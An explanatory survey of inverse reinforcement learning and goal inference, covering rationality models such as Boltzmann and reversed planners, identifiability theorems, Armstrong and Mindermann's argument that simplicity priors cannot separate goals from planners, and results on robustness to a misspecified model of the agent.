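# Robustness of inferred goals across assumed models of an agent's rationality

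## Inferring a goal from behaviour under an assumption about rationality

Goal inference is the attempt to work out what an agent wants by watching what it does. The agent may be a person, an animal, a robot or a computer program. Economists use formal methods called dynamic discrete choice, and computer scientists use inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the two fields started separately and arrived at much the same mathematics. The largest published application they know of is in Google Maps, where researchers inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips.

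Knowing an agent's goal helps most when predicting what it will do in conditions that its past behaviour doesn't cover. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily, and the rate has varied so little that economists could not learn from past data how people would respond to a lower one. They instead estimated what Danish car owners want and used those estimates to compute the response.

All such methods need an assumption about how the agent gets from what it wants to what it does, because the behaviour alone does not supply one. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, mention a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit. An observer who assumes that people do what they most want will conclude that this person wants to smoke, while one who allows for temptation may conclude from the same behaviour that the person wants not to.

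### States, actions, policies and rewards

A state describes the agent's situation at one moment in enough detail to determine what can happen next and how likely it is. An action is something the agent can do in that state, and it leads to a new state, sometimes by chance. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), 52 people played a street-crossing game. The state was a list of 113 numbers describing features such as the traffic and the crosswalks. The player had five actions: step in any of four directions, or do nothing.

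A policy specifies what the agent does, or the probability of each action, in every state. Observers usually see only a few stretches of behaviour and must guess the rest.

A goal attribution, the claim that an agent pursues a certain goal, usually takes the form of a reward function, which assigns a number to each state and action to represent what the agent wants. Because actions have later consequences, the theory also needs a measure of an action's long-run value. The standard measure is $Q(s,a)$, the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts as well as possible from then on. This total usually discounts later rewards by a fixed factor per step.

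The remaining piece is the rationality model, a rule that maps an agent's reward function to the policy it will follow. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call this rule a planner, and it contains all of the agent's rationality, irrationality and biases. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call it a behavioural model. IRL has to work backwards from the policy to the reward function.

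### Four simple rationality models

The optimal model assumes that the agent always takes an action with the highest $Q$. This is the oldest assumption in IRL, but under it a single mistake by the agent rules out its true goal. One fix is to assume that the agent chooses the best action except on a small share of occasions, say 5%. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) lists models of this type among those in common use.

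Boltzmann rationality makes better actions exponentially more probable:

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q(s,a')}}$$

The sum runs over all actions available in state $s$. The parameter $\beta$ sets how reliably the agent picks the best one. At $\beta = 0$ the agent chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows without limit its behaviour approaches that of the optimal model. At values in between, the agent often makes mistakes that lose little value but seldom makes ones that lose a lot, a pattern the flat 5% error does not capture.

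Economists derive a formula of the same form from different assumptions. As Rawat and Rust explain, they assume that the agent always takes the best action, but that its liking for each option shifts in ways an observer cannot see. If these shifts follow one particular probability distribution, the agent's choices look random to the observer and have the Boltzmann form. The formula can therefore represent either an agent's errors or an observer's missing information.

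Inference also requires a value for $\beta$. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) notes that earlier work often left $\beta$ out, which amounts to setting it to 1, or fixed it by rule of thumb. Most current Bayesian methods still require the designer to specify it, according to *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

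A short-sighted agent neglects distant consequences. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) models this in two ways. In one, the agent discounts future rewards more steeply than the task warrants. In the other, it looks a fixed number of steps ahead and ignores everything beyond, so an agent with a horizon of one step considers only the immediate reward. Real foresight seems to vary from moment to moment. When Kim and colleagues replaced the usual assumption of unlimited planning with a planning depth that depended on the state, their method correctly predicted 65% of players' actions in episodes it had not learned from, up from 55%.

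The reversed model describes an agent that works against its own goal. Armstrong and Mindermann define it for any planner $p$ by the equation $-p(R) = p(-R)$: the reversed planner with reward $R$ does whatever the ordinary planner would do with every reward turned negative. As psychology this is far-fetched. It matters because an agent that reliably avoids $R$ and an agent that reliably pursues $-R$ behave identically in every state, so no observation of either could tell them apart. (It is also a special case of a wider theorem, that any goal fits any behaviour under some rationality model.)

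### Bayes' rule for goals

Bayes' rule turns a rationality model into an inference. Write $R$ for a candidate goal, $B$ for the observed behaviour and $M$ for the rationality model:

$$P(R \mid B, M) = \frac{P(B \mid R, M)\,P(R)}{\sum_{R'} P(B \mid R', M)\,P(R')}$$

$P(R)$ is the prior, the probability the observer gave the goal before seeing the behaviour. $P(B \mid R, M)$ is the likelihood, the probability that an agent with that goal would behave as this one did. The left-hand side is the posterior, the probability of the goal given the behaviour. The denominator only makes the posteriors add up to 1.

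Suppose now that someone wants to do without $M$ and asks simply how probable the behaviour is, given the goal. The question has no answer yet. A wish for coffee does not make walking into a café probable or improbable until something is said about how the agent acts on its wishes. Armstrong and Mindermann put the point as an equation, here in the notation above:

$$P(B \mid R) = \sum_{M} P(B \mid R, M)\,P(M)$$

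The left-hand side is undefined until the observer assigns a probability $P(M)$ to each rationality model $M$. Choosing a single model is the special case in which that model has probability 1.

Evans and colleagues take this more general approach, inferring an agent's preferences, beliefs and biases together from the same actions. They still begin with a list of the kinds of agent they will consider and a prior over that list. Most other work assumes a single model of the agent. Bajgar and colleagues observe that Bayesian IRL can accommodate different models, since each one just gives a different likelihood function. This flexibility is convenient, but it also means that the inference is as easy to compute with a bad model as with a good one.

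### A choice between two shops

A small example shows how much the inferred goal can depend on $M$. An agent walks down a street with two shops, one near and one far, and will enter exactly one of them. It does not care how far it walks. Its favourite shop is worth 1 more to it than the other, and only this difference affects the figures below. The observer gives each shop a prior probability of 50% of being the favourite. The agent enters the near shop.

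With equal priors, the posterior for "prefers the near shop" is the likelihood of the turn under that goal, divided by the sum of the turn's likelihoods under both goals. Under the Boltzmann model with $\beta = 1$, the agent enters its favourite shop with probability $e/(e+1)$, or 73%, and the other shop with probability 27%. The posterior is 0.73/(0.73 + 0.27), which is also 73%. The same calculation gives the posteriors for the other models.

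| Rationality model | Chance of this turn if the agent prefers the near shop | Chance of this turn if it prefers the far shop | Posterior for "prefers the near shop" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal with 5% error | 95% | 5% | 95% |
| Boltzmann, β = 1 | 73% | 27% | 73% |
| Short-sighted, cannot see the far shop | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Reversed Boltzmann, β = 1 | 27% | 73% | 27% |

The short-sighted agent knows of only one shop and enters it regardless of its tastes, so the observer learns nothing about those tastes from its turn and keeps the prior. Under the reversed model, the turn is evidence against a preference for the near shop.

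The first two rows differ only in how reliable they take the agent to be. Boltzmann rationality with $\beta$ at about 2.9 would also give 95%. Ghosal and colleagues prove that assuming a higher $\beta$ generally makes the inference more confident, whether or not the agent is that rational. However, the two models respond differently to a change in stakes. If the favourite were worth 2 more instead of 1, the Boltzmann figure at $\beta = 1$ would rise to 88%, while the 5% error model would stay at 95%.

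Observing more behaviour of the same kind can make the models disagree more. Suppose the agent walks down the street on three separate days, choosing afresh each time, and goes into the near shop on all three. The 5% error model now gives over 99.9% and the Boltzmann model 95%, while the short-sighted model still gives 50% and the reversed model has fallen to 5%. A different kind of observation can help with some of the models. If both shops are in view, even the short-sighted agent's choice becomes informative. This doesn't help with the reversed model, which fits the new choice as well as it fitted the old one.

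Assumptions less odd than a reversed agent can also change which goal is inferred. Evans and colleagues simulated someone choosing where to eat, who went to a doughnut shop twice and a vegetarian café once. A model that treats departures from the best choice as random noise infers a preference for doughnuts. Their own model allowed for hyperbolic discounting, in which an agent weighs immediate rewards so heavily that it abandons its earlier plans. Under that model, the probability that the agent prefers the café and gave in to temptation on the way was 0.59.

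### Two meanings of robustness

An observer who has seen these figures will want to know whether a given goal attribution is robust. In *Some varieties of robustness*, Woodward (2006) warns that people use the word for several different notions, and then apply arguments that support one notion to another without examining whether they still hold. Goal inference involves at least two notions of robustness.

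One question is whether, and how badly, an inference goes wrong when the observer assumes the wrong model of the agent's rationality. Skalse and Abate formalise this question. Let $f$ be the assumed model and $g$ the true one, each a function from reward functions to policies. The observer sees the policy $g(R)$ and looks for a reward function $R'$ with $f(R') = g(R)$. Apart from some side conditions, $f$ is robust to misspecification with $g$ if every such $R'$ is equivalent to the true $R$. The investigator decides beforehand which differences between reward functions matter for equivalence.

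In the street with two shops, an observer who assumes 5% error when the agent is really Boltzmann-rational with $\beta = 1$ still ranks the right goal first on average, but with too much confidence. If the agent is really short-sighted, the observer's 95% confidence is unfounded. Sometimes no goal fits the behaviour under the assumed model. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) simulated 100 drives by a driver with limited attention, then fitted rewards on the assumption that its attention was unlimited. Even when the driver's randomness and discount rate were also fitted, the resulting model failed to capture how the driver behaved.

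The other notion concerns agreement among models. Nobody knows the true model, so the investigator tries several and finds that they all lead to the same goal. *Robustness analysis* (Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen, 2023) describes the general practice, common from ecology to economics, of varying a model's features and checking which results stay the same. It reports disagreement about whether a result deserves more belief because it stays the same. In IRL, for example, Kim and colleagues found that the reward they inferred with limited foresight was consistent with the one that the standard method infers with unlimited planning. This consistency does not by itself show that both methods have found what the players wanted.

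The admissible set is the set of rationality models that an investigator takes seriously, and a goal attribution is robust if the same behaviour supports it under every model in that set. The question from here on is whether robustness is itself a reason to believe the attribution. In the shop example, "prefers the near shop" is robust if the admissible set contains only the 5% error model and the Boltzmann model, but not if it also contains the short-sighted model. The two models that agree both assume that the agent can see both shops and tends to enter the one it likes better. Their agreement might be further evidence about the agent, or it might only reflect this shared assumption.

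## Proofs that behaviour alone does not fix a goal

The observer of the two shops saw between one and three choices. To find out how much more data could help, theorists suppose that the observer knows the agent's entire policy. Even then, several reward functions usually remain possible, a condition they call partial identifiability. How many remain depends mainly on whether the observer also knows the rationality model.

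Ng and Russell already described the problem in 2000. They took the agent to be optimal and let its reward depend only on the state it is in. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate their theorem. A policy $\pi$ is optimal for the reward $R$ exactly when, for every action $a$,

$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ge 0$$

Here $P_\pi$ and $P_a$ are tables of the probabilities of moving between states under the policy $\pi$ and under the action $a$, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The expression $(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R$ gives the total discounted reward the agent can expect from each state if it follows $\pi$. The inequality therefore means that the agent would not do better in any state by switching to $a$ for one step.

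Every $R$ that satisfies the inequality is a goal the agent might have. A reward of zero everywhere satisfies it, because every policy is then equally good. If $R$ satisfies it, so does any positive multiple of $R$, and the sum of any two solutions is also a solution.

### Changes to a reward that behaviour cannot reveal

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly which changes to a reward function leave the agent's behaviour unchanged. They let the reward depend on the state, the action and the next state $s'$. Three kinds of change matter most.

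The simplest way to change rewards without changing optimal behaviour is rescaling, which multiplies every reward by the same positive number. For example, an optimal agent enters its favourite shop whether it values that shop at 1 more than the other or 1,000 more.

Potential shaping is less obvious. It assigns each state an arbitrary number $\Phi(s)$, the potential, and increases the reward for every move from a state $s$ to a next state $s'$ by

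$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 walks around a town, and let the potential be 10 in the town square and 0 everywhere else. The new reward function adds 9 points when the agent enters the square and subtracts 10 when it leaves. If the agent leaves one step after entering, discounting reduces that loss to 9, so the visit adds zero to its total reward. If it stays longer, it loses 1 point for each extra step, but the discounted total is still zero. An observer therefore can't tell an agent that is indifferent to the square from one that loves arriving there and hates leaving. Adding the same constant to every reward is a special case, in which all states have equal potential.

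The last change, which Skalse and colleagues call $S'$-redistribution, moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the expected reward the same. For example, suppose a ferry is late half the time. One traveller gets 4 points whether or not it is late, and another gets 8 points if it is on time and nothing if it is late. Both expect 4 points from boarding, so both would take a bus worth 5 points instead.

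The rationality model determines which of these changes cannot be detected from behaviour. Besides the optimal and Boltzmann models, Skalse and colleagues also consider maximum causal entropy, which describes an agent that maximises its reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices random. The resulting policy has the same exponential form as the Boltzmann policy but uses a different $Q$. A Boltzmann agent evaluates each action as if it would act perfectly afterwards, whereas a maximum-causal-entropy agent accounts for its own later randomness.

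| Change to the reward | Optimal | Boltzmann, β known | Maximum causal entropy, weight of the bonus known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaling | Hidden | Visible | Visible |
| Potential shaping | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |
| Redistribution over next states | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |
| Making the inferior actions worse | Hidden | Visible | Visible |

The last row shows why optimal behaviour is the least informative of the three. An optimal agent's choices show which actions are best, but not how much worse the others are. A Boltzmann agent makes mistakes, and how often it takes a worse action shows how much worse that action is than the best one. This only works if the observer knows $\beta$, because the policy depends on the product of $\beta$ and the reward. An observer who doesn't know $\beta$ cannot tell a careful agent with weak preferences from a careless one with strong preferences.

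The remaining ambiguity is harmless for some purposes. Skalse and Abate prove that if the agent is Boltzmann-rational, every reward function that fits its policy ranks all policies in the same order. A robot that optimised any of these reward functions in the same environment would therefore serve the agent equally well. If the agent is instead optimal, the reward functions that fit its behaviour agree on which policies are best but can rank the rest differently.

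The guarantee also fails when the environment changes. If the ferry company makes nine crossings in ten punctual, the traveller who gets 8 points for punctuality now expects 7.2 and switches from the bus to the ferry, while the one who gets 4 points regardless keeps taking the bus. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever an action's outcome probabilities differ between the old environment and the new one, redistribution can give that action any expected reward in the new environment without changing the fit to the old one. The theorem requires rewards that can vary with the next state, so it does not apply to rewards that depend only on the state and action.

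### Watching the agent in several environments

If one environment leaves a goal ambiguous, observing the same agent in another may resolve the ambiguity. Amin and Singh study how much this can help, and they distinguish two sources of ambiguity. Representational unidentifiability covers differences that no environment could expose, such as whether an optimal agent's rewards are in dollars or in cents. They consider it superficial, because two such reward functions are the same incentives in different units. They also include the constant reward in this category, since no experiment can rule out that the agent is indifferent and behaves as it does by chance. Experimental unidentifiability covers differences that the environments observed so far have not exposed but others would.

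In one example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square $x$. It may value only $x$, or it may also value another square, $y$, a little less, and pass through $y$ whenever that adds no steps. Moving the walls can distinguish the two explanations. In one rebuilt maze, the agent's route shows that it does value $y$. In another, it goes to $y$ when $y$ is at most 4 steps away and $x$ is at least 11, which indicates roughly how much it values each square.

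An experimenter who could build any environment would need few experiments to measure how much an agent values each state. In Amin and Singh's method, the agent first chooses between pairs of states. Many pairs fit into one experiment, so each round halves the number of candidates for the best state, and the same procedure finds the worst. For every other state, the agent then chooses between staying there and taking a gamble between the best and worst states. Adjusting the odds until the agent is indifferent gives the state's value on a scale from 0 to 1. The number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of $d/\epsilon$, where $d$ is the number of states and $\epsilon$ is the permitted error. For 100 states and an error of 0.01, about 20 experiments are needed.

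No real experimenter has such powers, but one could move walls, and Amin and Singh also simulated that case. Their agents moved around a grid of 100 squares, of which one was worth 10 points, five were worth 1 point each and the rest were worth nothing. With a single maze, even the best of the many settings they tried gave an estimate that was wrong by more than 5 points for at least one square.

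Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, get by with two environments, because they study maximum-causal-entropy agents, whose choice probabilities carry more information. They consider rewards that depend on the state and action only, which excludes redistribution from the start. For a single environment they show that one can choose any function $v$ of the states and find exactly one reward function that produces the observed policy $\pi$ and makes $v(s)$ the long-run value of being in state $s$:

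$$f(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s') + v(s)$$

$T$ gives the probabilities of the next states and $\lambda$ is the weight of the bonus for randomness. Counting unknowns makes the result plausible. With 10 states and 5 actions, the reward function has 50 numbers, but the policy supplies only 40 independent ones because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. The missing 10 are the values $v(s)$.

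The policy mixes what the agent gets now with what it expects to get later. A second environment, or a second discount factor, can separate the two. Suppose the agent in the town square example has the same rewards but now discounts at 0.5 per step. Under the shaped reward, entering the square still gains 9 points, but leaving one step later now loses only 5, so a visit gains 4 points overall and the agent should go out of its way to make one. If it doesn't, the observer can discard the shaped reward. Cao and colleagues prove that two sufficiently different environments determine the reward up to an added constant, provided that some single reward fits both policies. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states that the reward stays ambiguous if one potential in the first environment and another in the second can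 turn it into the same shaped reward. Two environments that are only just different enough are of little practical use, because small errors in the estimated policies then become large errors in the reward.

All these results assume the observer knows the agent's rationality model. If that model is right and the environments are varied enough, the remaining ambiguity about the goal is mostly the choice of units for reward.

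### Every goal fits every behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann drop the assumption of a known rationality model. Their observer knows the environment and the agent's complete policy $\pi$, and must split that policy into a planner $p$ and a reward $R$ such that $p(R) = \pi$, which they call a compatible pair. Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that forms a compatible pair with that reward.

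To prove this, let $p$ be the planner that ignores its input and always outputs $\pi$. Then $p(R) = \pi$ for every $R$. In the street with two shops, an agent whose planner is "enter the near shop, whatever you want" enters the near shop whether it wants that shop, the far shop or to be left alone.

Observing the agent in more environments does not help here, although it helped Amin and Singh. One can treat the choice of environment as part of the state, so that a single policy specifies what the agent does in every environment. A planner that outputs this policy regardless of its input then reproduces all of the agent's behaviour. Every compatible pair of planner and reward predicts the same actions in every environment, so any of them will do for predicting or imitating the agent. The ambiguity is a problem for someone who wants to help the agent, or to know what it would do if it planned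 better.

In a blog post on the same result, Armstrong describes an agent that repeatedly presses button 1. When an outsider presses a third button, X, the agent switches to button 2, and at the next press of X it switches back. That is its complete program, so there is nothing more to learn about its behaviour, but the program fits three different accounts of what the agent wants. It may like button 1, in which case X is a kind of coercion. It may like button 2, in which case X frees it from some constraint. Or X may change its tastes, so that it always does what it currently likes.

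Regret measures the harm that an assistant acting on the agent's behalf could do by choosing the wrong compatible pair. It is the difference between the most reward the agent could have received and the reward the agent gets from the assistant's policy. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem that Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017, which shows that whatever the assistant does, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret possible for any policy and any reward function.

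The half comes from comparing two reward functions. The first is the one with the widest gap between its best policy, worth $b$, and its worst, worth $w$. The second is its negative, which makes the worst policy the best. If the assistant's policy is worth $v$ under the first reward function, its regret is $b - v$ under the first and $v - w$ under the second. These regrets add up to $b - w$, so at least one of them is half of that or more. An assistant that has to pick one of the two shops can achieve the best possible worst case by tossing a coin, which loses half the difference on average whichever shop the agent prefers.

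A NeurIPS 2018 reviewer of the paper thought this part contained little new, since Everitt and colleagues had proved much the same for corrupted rewards. The reviewer advised the authors to emphasize their argument about simplicity more.

### Why a simplicity prior does not help

Theorems of this type, called "no free lunch" theorems, seldom worry scientists, because infinitely many curves pass through any set of data points and people choose a simple one. Someone could likewise object that the planner "enter the near shop, whatever you want" is contrived and that Occam's razor will rule it out.

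To test the objection, Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the object. A simplicity prior gives a pair $(p, R)$ more probability the shorter its shortest program is. In a common version, each additional bit halves the probability. They construct three pairs that fit any policy $\pi$ but that nobody would accept as an account of a person.

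- The indifferent pair combines a reward of zero everywhere with the planner that always outputs $\pi$. Applied to the daily smoker who wishes to quit, it describes someone who wants nothing and smokes because that is what they do.
- The greedy pair has a planner that takes whichever action earns the most immediate reward, and a reward of 1 for doing what $\pi$ prescribes and 0 for anything else. On this account the smoker's one desire is to do exactly what they in fact do.
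- The anti-greedy pair negates both parts of the greedy pair. Its planner picks the action with the least immediate reward, and the smoker loses a point for every action they take.

The argument that these pairs are simple has two steps. First, applying $p$ to $R$ produces $\pi$, so the shortest program for $\pi$ is at most slightly longer than the shortest program for any compatible pair. Second, a few lines of code turn a program for $\pi$ into a program for any of the three degenerate pairs. Each of the three is therefore at most a constant number of bits, $c$, more complex than the simplest compatible pair, however complicated the agent is.

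A similar argument applies to the reversed models of the previous section. Reversing the planner and negating the reward adds at most two minus signs to the program for a planner-reward pair, so Occam's razor can do little to distinguish a person's real goal from its exact opposite.

A goal and its negation can both explain the same behaviour through ordinary reasoning. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds a full house, which only one unlikely hand could beat, but Bob has been betting with great confidence. Alice calls. She may want money and have worked out from the cards that she is probably ahead. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have concluded from his manner that he has the better hand. The two rewards are exact negatives of each other in this situation.

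Other measures of simplicity do not clearly do better. One proposal penalises a program's running time as well as its length. This does not rule out the indifferent pair, which takes about as long to run as the policy. Nor does it rule out the greedy and anti-greedy pairs if the planner may read the reward function's code instead of only calling it. Requiring a simple reward or a simple planner does not help either, since a reward of zero is as simple as possible and the greedy planner is almost as simple as a planner can be. In a note introducing Armstrong's post, Rohin Shah observes that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and does not clearly extend to the complexity penalties used in machine learning, though Shah takes it as a hint that they would fail too.

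### The proof and the conjecture

The proof shows that the degenerate pairs are nearly as simple as any pair can be. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, for three reasons, that the pairs people would call reasonable are far more complex. If so, a simplicity prior would favour the degenerate pairs.

A reasonable account of human bias would need to be detailed. In one experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable planner would have to get such details right. Judgements of rationality also vary between Americans and Indians, between people of the same culture, and even in one person before and after hearing an argument, so any particular judgement contains information that the behaviour does not. Finally, philosophers and economists have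 long looked for a simple method of inferring goals from behaviour and have not found one.

These grounds are suggestive, but they do not establish the conjecture, which requires a reasonable pair to be more complex than the shortest program for the behaviour. Showing that the pair is complex is not enough, because human behaviour is complex too. The second ground addresses this comparison, but if a reasonable pair happened to be that shortest program, its information about biases would add no complexity. Perhaps brains contain something like a goal and a planner, and describing them is the shortest way to describe what people do. Nobody has ruled this out. One NeurIPS reviewer initially called the corresponding assumption in the submitted draft strong and unjustified, but found it plausible after reading the authors' reply.

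If the conjecture is false, the result is weaker but still holds. A reasonable pair would then be among the simplest, but so would its negation and the three degenerate pairs, so Occam's razor would give no strong reason to choose it.

How far a simplicity prior could favour one planner-reward pair over another depends on the constant $c$. The proof also depends on the choice of programming language, because Kolmogorov complexity is always relative to a language. In a contrived language, the correct account of human goals could be the one-character program "0" while all its rivals were extremely long. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their result to "reasonable" languages, in which basic operations such as applying a planner to a reward, picking the largest of several numbers or inserting two minus signs add at most $c$ bits. They say only that $c$ should seem intuitively low.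 Each bit changes the odds by a factor of two, so a $c$ of 3 would limit the odds between two pairs to 8 to 1, while with a $c$ of 100 the theorem would exclude almost nothing. The same NeurIPS reviewer raised this complaint about the draft and asked for an upper bound.

The worry seems minor for the negated pair, because two minus signs add little length in any language that people use. The degenerate pairs also take only a few lines to construct. Someone could still choose a language in which human goals have short descriptions, but that would amount to assuming the answer in the prior.

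The argument may also appear to prove too much. "Laws" that merely list every event in history can describe the universe, and the list need not be much longer than the shortest description of the same events. Yet few people conclude that Occam's razor is useless in physics. This is partly because physicists mostly want predictions. A theory that correctly predicted every possible experiment would give them nearly everything they want, even if it were badly organised. But an observer can have all the predictions about an agent and still not know its goal. Insofar as physicists care which part of a theory is law and which is initial condition, they may well face a milder version of the same difficulty.

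### Normative assumptions

People regularly attribute goals to each other and often agree, even though the theorem applies to them as much as to any algorithm. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they did not learn by observing behaviour. They call these normative assumptions, because they concern what counts as approximately rational and which goals are likely. The idea goes back to David Hume's claim that no description of what is the case implies anything about what ought to be. Here, the agent's behaviour is the "is" and its reward function is the "ought".

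Asking people what they want does not avoid the need for such assumptions. An answer is also behaviour, and to believe it we must assume that people usually know what they want and report it honestly. That assumption is often good, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people's reports of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

Knowing how the agent works inside may help identify its goal. If Alice's decision procedure computes her chances from the cards and calls when they exceed 50%, she is playing for money. If it estimates them from Bob's behaviour and calls when they are below 50%, she is playing to lose. But this inference depends on knowing which quantity in the procedure represents her chance of winning. Variable names might reveal this in a program, but a brain has no such labels.

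A more optimistic reply is that the necessary assumptions are few and obvious. One reader of Armstrong's post described using a knife to make a sandwich that morning. The negated reward implies that the reader would rather have used the knife on themselves, and the zero reward implies that they did not mind either way, so this one harmless action seems to eliminate both. Armstrong answered that each such judgement contributes at most one bit of information, and that a vast number of slightly less absurd rewards would remain. Both have a point, but the action alone does not eliminate the two rewards, since a reversed planner with a negated reward also makes the sandwich. Eliminating them also requires the belief that people do not want to be stabbed.

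Another reader proposed a more general rule, that the planner should be much better than chance at achieving the reward. This excludes the indifferent and anti-greedy pairs and most negated ones, but not the greedy pair, whose planner achieves its reward perfectly. A reply pointed out that the rule could also be false. If people's actions are making the future worse in ways they don't understand, an observer who applied the rule would conclude that they want a worse future.

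The methods of the previous section all contain normative assumptions of this kind. Choosing Boltzmann rationality is one, and so is the list of possible agents that Evans and colleagues start from. Other researchers try to learn the planner from data, but they also need a starting assumption. Agreement between people shows that they share normative assumptions, not that those assumptions are right.

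### Robustness over a chosen set

These results imply that no goal attribution can be robust across all possible rationality models, which is the set an investigator would admit if they distrusted every normative assumption. That set includes a planner that ignores its reward. Under this model, the behaviour is equally probable whatever the agent wants, so it supports no goal over any other. The set also includes the reverse of every planner in it, and under the reverse, evidence for a goal becomes evidence for the opposite goal. A goal attribution can therefore be robust only across a set that somebody has chosen, and the agent's behaviour cannot justify that choice.

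Giving each model a probability, instead of either including or excluding it, makes the problem less severe. If the observer considers every planner exactly as probable as its reverse, the behaviour is as probable under $R$ as under $-R$, and no observation changes the odds between them. Any imbalance makes learning possible, but only up to a limit. In the two-shop example, if the observer gives a probability of 90% to the Boltzmann model with $\beta = 1$ and 10% to its reverse, one visit to the near shop raises the probability that the agent prefers it from 50% to 68%, and three visits raise it to 86%. No number of visits can raise it past 90%, because the observer never learns which of the two models is correct.

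If the observer drops the reversed model, the ceiling disappears. Almost anyone studying human shoppers would drop it, with good reason, but that reason comes from what they already believe about people.

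## Proofs about how wrong a rationality model can be

An investigator who rules out the reversed and reward-ignoring models still has to choose among more sensible ones, none of which describes a real person exactly. So it matters how far the assumed model can be from the truth before the inferred goal goes wrong. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which errors the standard models tolerate, and in later papers they argue that IRL is highly sensitive to the rest. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more hopeful, finding that under certain assumptions a small error in the model causes only a small error in the inferred goal.

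### What counts as robust

The observer again knows the agent's complete policy. Skalse and Abate's definition of robustness, sketched earlier without its side conditions, has four parts. The assumed model $f$ is robust to misspecification with the true model $g$ if all four hold for any reward functions $R_1$ and $R_2$:

- If $f(R_1) = g(R_2)$, then $R_1$ and $R_2$ are equivalent. Here $R_2$ is the agent's real goal and $R_1$ is a goal that the observer could infer from its behaviour.
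- Every policy that $g$ can produce is one that $f$ can produce too. Otherwise the agent could do something impossible under the assumed model, and the result would depend on how the particular algorithm handles that.
- If $f(R_1) = f(R_2)$, then $R_1$ and $R_2$ are equivalent. In other words, the observer would find the right goal if the assumed model were true.
- $f$ and $g$ differ, since otherwise there is no misspecification.

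The third condition matters even though the assumed model is not true, because it excludes cases where the observer infers the right goal by luck. Suppose that under the assumed model, people who mildly prefer tea and people who mildly prefer coffee both toss a coin, so the observer cannot tell them apart. If the real agents always act as if their preference were strong, the observer always identifies the favourite drink, but only because these agents never toss a coin.

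Skalse and Abate use two standards of equivalence. Under the weaker standard, two reward functions are equivalent if they have the same optimal policies in the given environment. This is enough for an assistant that can find the best policy. Under the stricter standard, the two must rank all policies in the same order, which is needed when an assistant has to choose between second-best options. Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions meet the stricter standard exactly when rescaling, potential shaping and redistribution over next states can turn one into the other.

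### What the standard models tolerate

A short lemma shows that a model $f$ satisfying the third condition is robust to misspecification with $g$ exactly when the true agent, whatever its goal, behaves as the assumed agent would with some equivalent goal. If the true agent behaves this way, the observer infers a goal equivalent to that one, and so to the real one. Conversely, if the observer always infers a goal equivalent to the real one, then the assumed agent with the inferred goal would behave as the true agent does.

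The result for the optimal model follows almost immediately from the lemma. Under the weaker standard, equivalent goals have the same optimal policies, so replacing one with the other doesn't change what an optimal agent does. No true model other than the assumed one can meet the condition, so the optimal model is not robust to any error. Under the stricter standard, the optimal model fails the third condition, except in the trivial case of one state and two actions, because goals with the same best policy can rank other policies differently.

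A Boltzmann agent's behaviour reveals more than which actions are best, so the Boltzmann model can be somewhat wrong about the agent and still work. The table shows which true agents each model still works for, assuming the observer has the right discount factor and environment model.

| Assumed model | Inferred goal has the right optimal policies | Inferred goal ranks all policies correctly |
|---|---|---|
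| Optimal | For no other kind of agent | For no other kind of agent |
| Boltzmann | If the agent gives every action some probability, and its most probable actions in each state are exactly the best ones | If the agent is Boltzmann-rational with a different β |
| Maximum causal entropy | If the agent always acts like a maximum-causal-entropy agent whose goal has the same optimal policies | If the agent maximises causal entropy with a different weight on the bonus |

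The true $\beta$ may even differ from goal to goal. If it differs from state to state, for example because the agent takes more care at busy crossings, the ranking can be wrong but the optimal policies are still right. The requirement that every action have nonzero probability matters little in practice. Skalse and Abate expect most sensible algorithms to treat an action the agent never takes as one it takes very rarely.

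In the two-shop example, the agent prefers the near shop by 1 point and follows the 5% error model, so it enters the near shop 95% of the time. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality with $\beta = 1$ would infer a difference of $\ln(0.95/0.05)$, or about 2.9 points. This is nearly three times too large, but the observer still correctly infers which shop the agent prefers. The same is true for any agent that enters its favourite shop more than half the time, whatever causes its errors.

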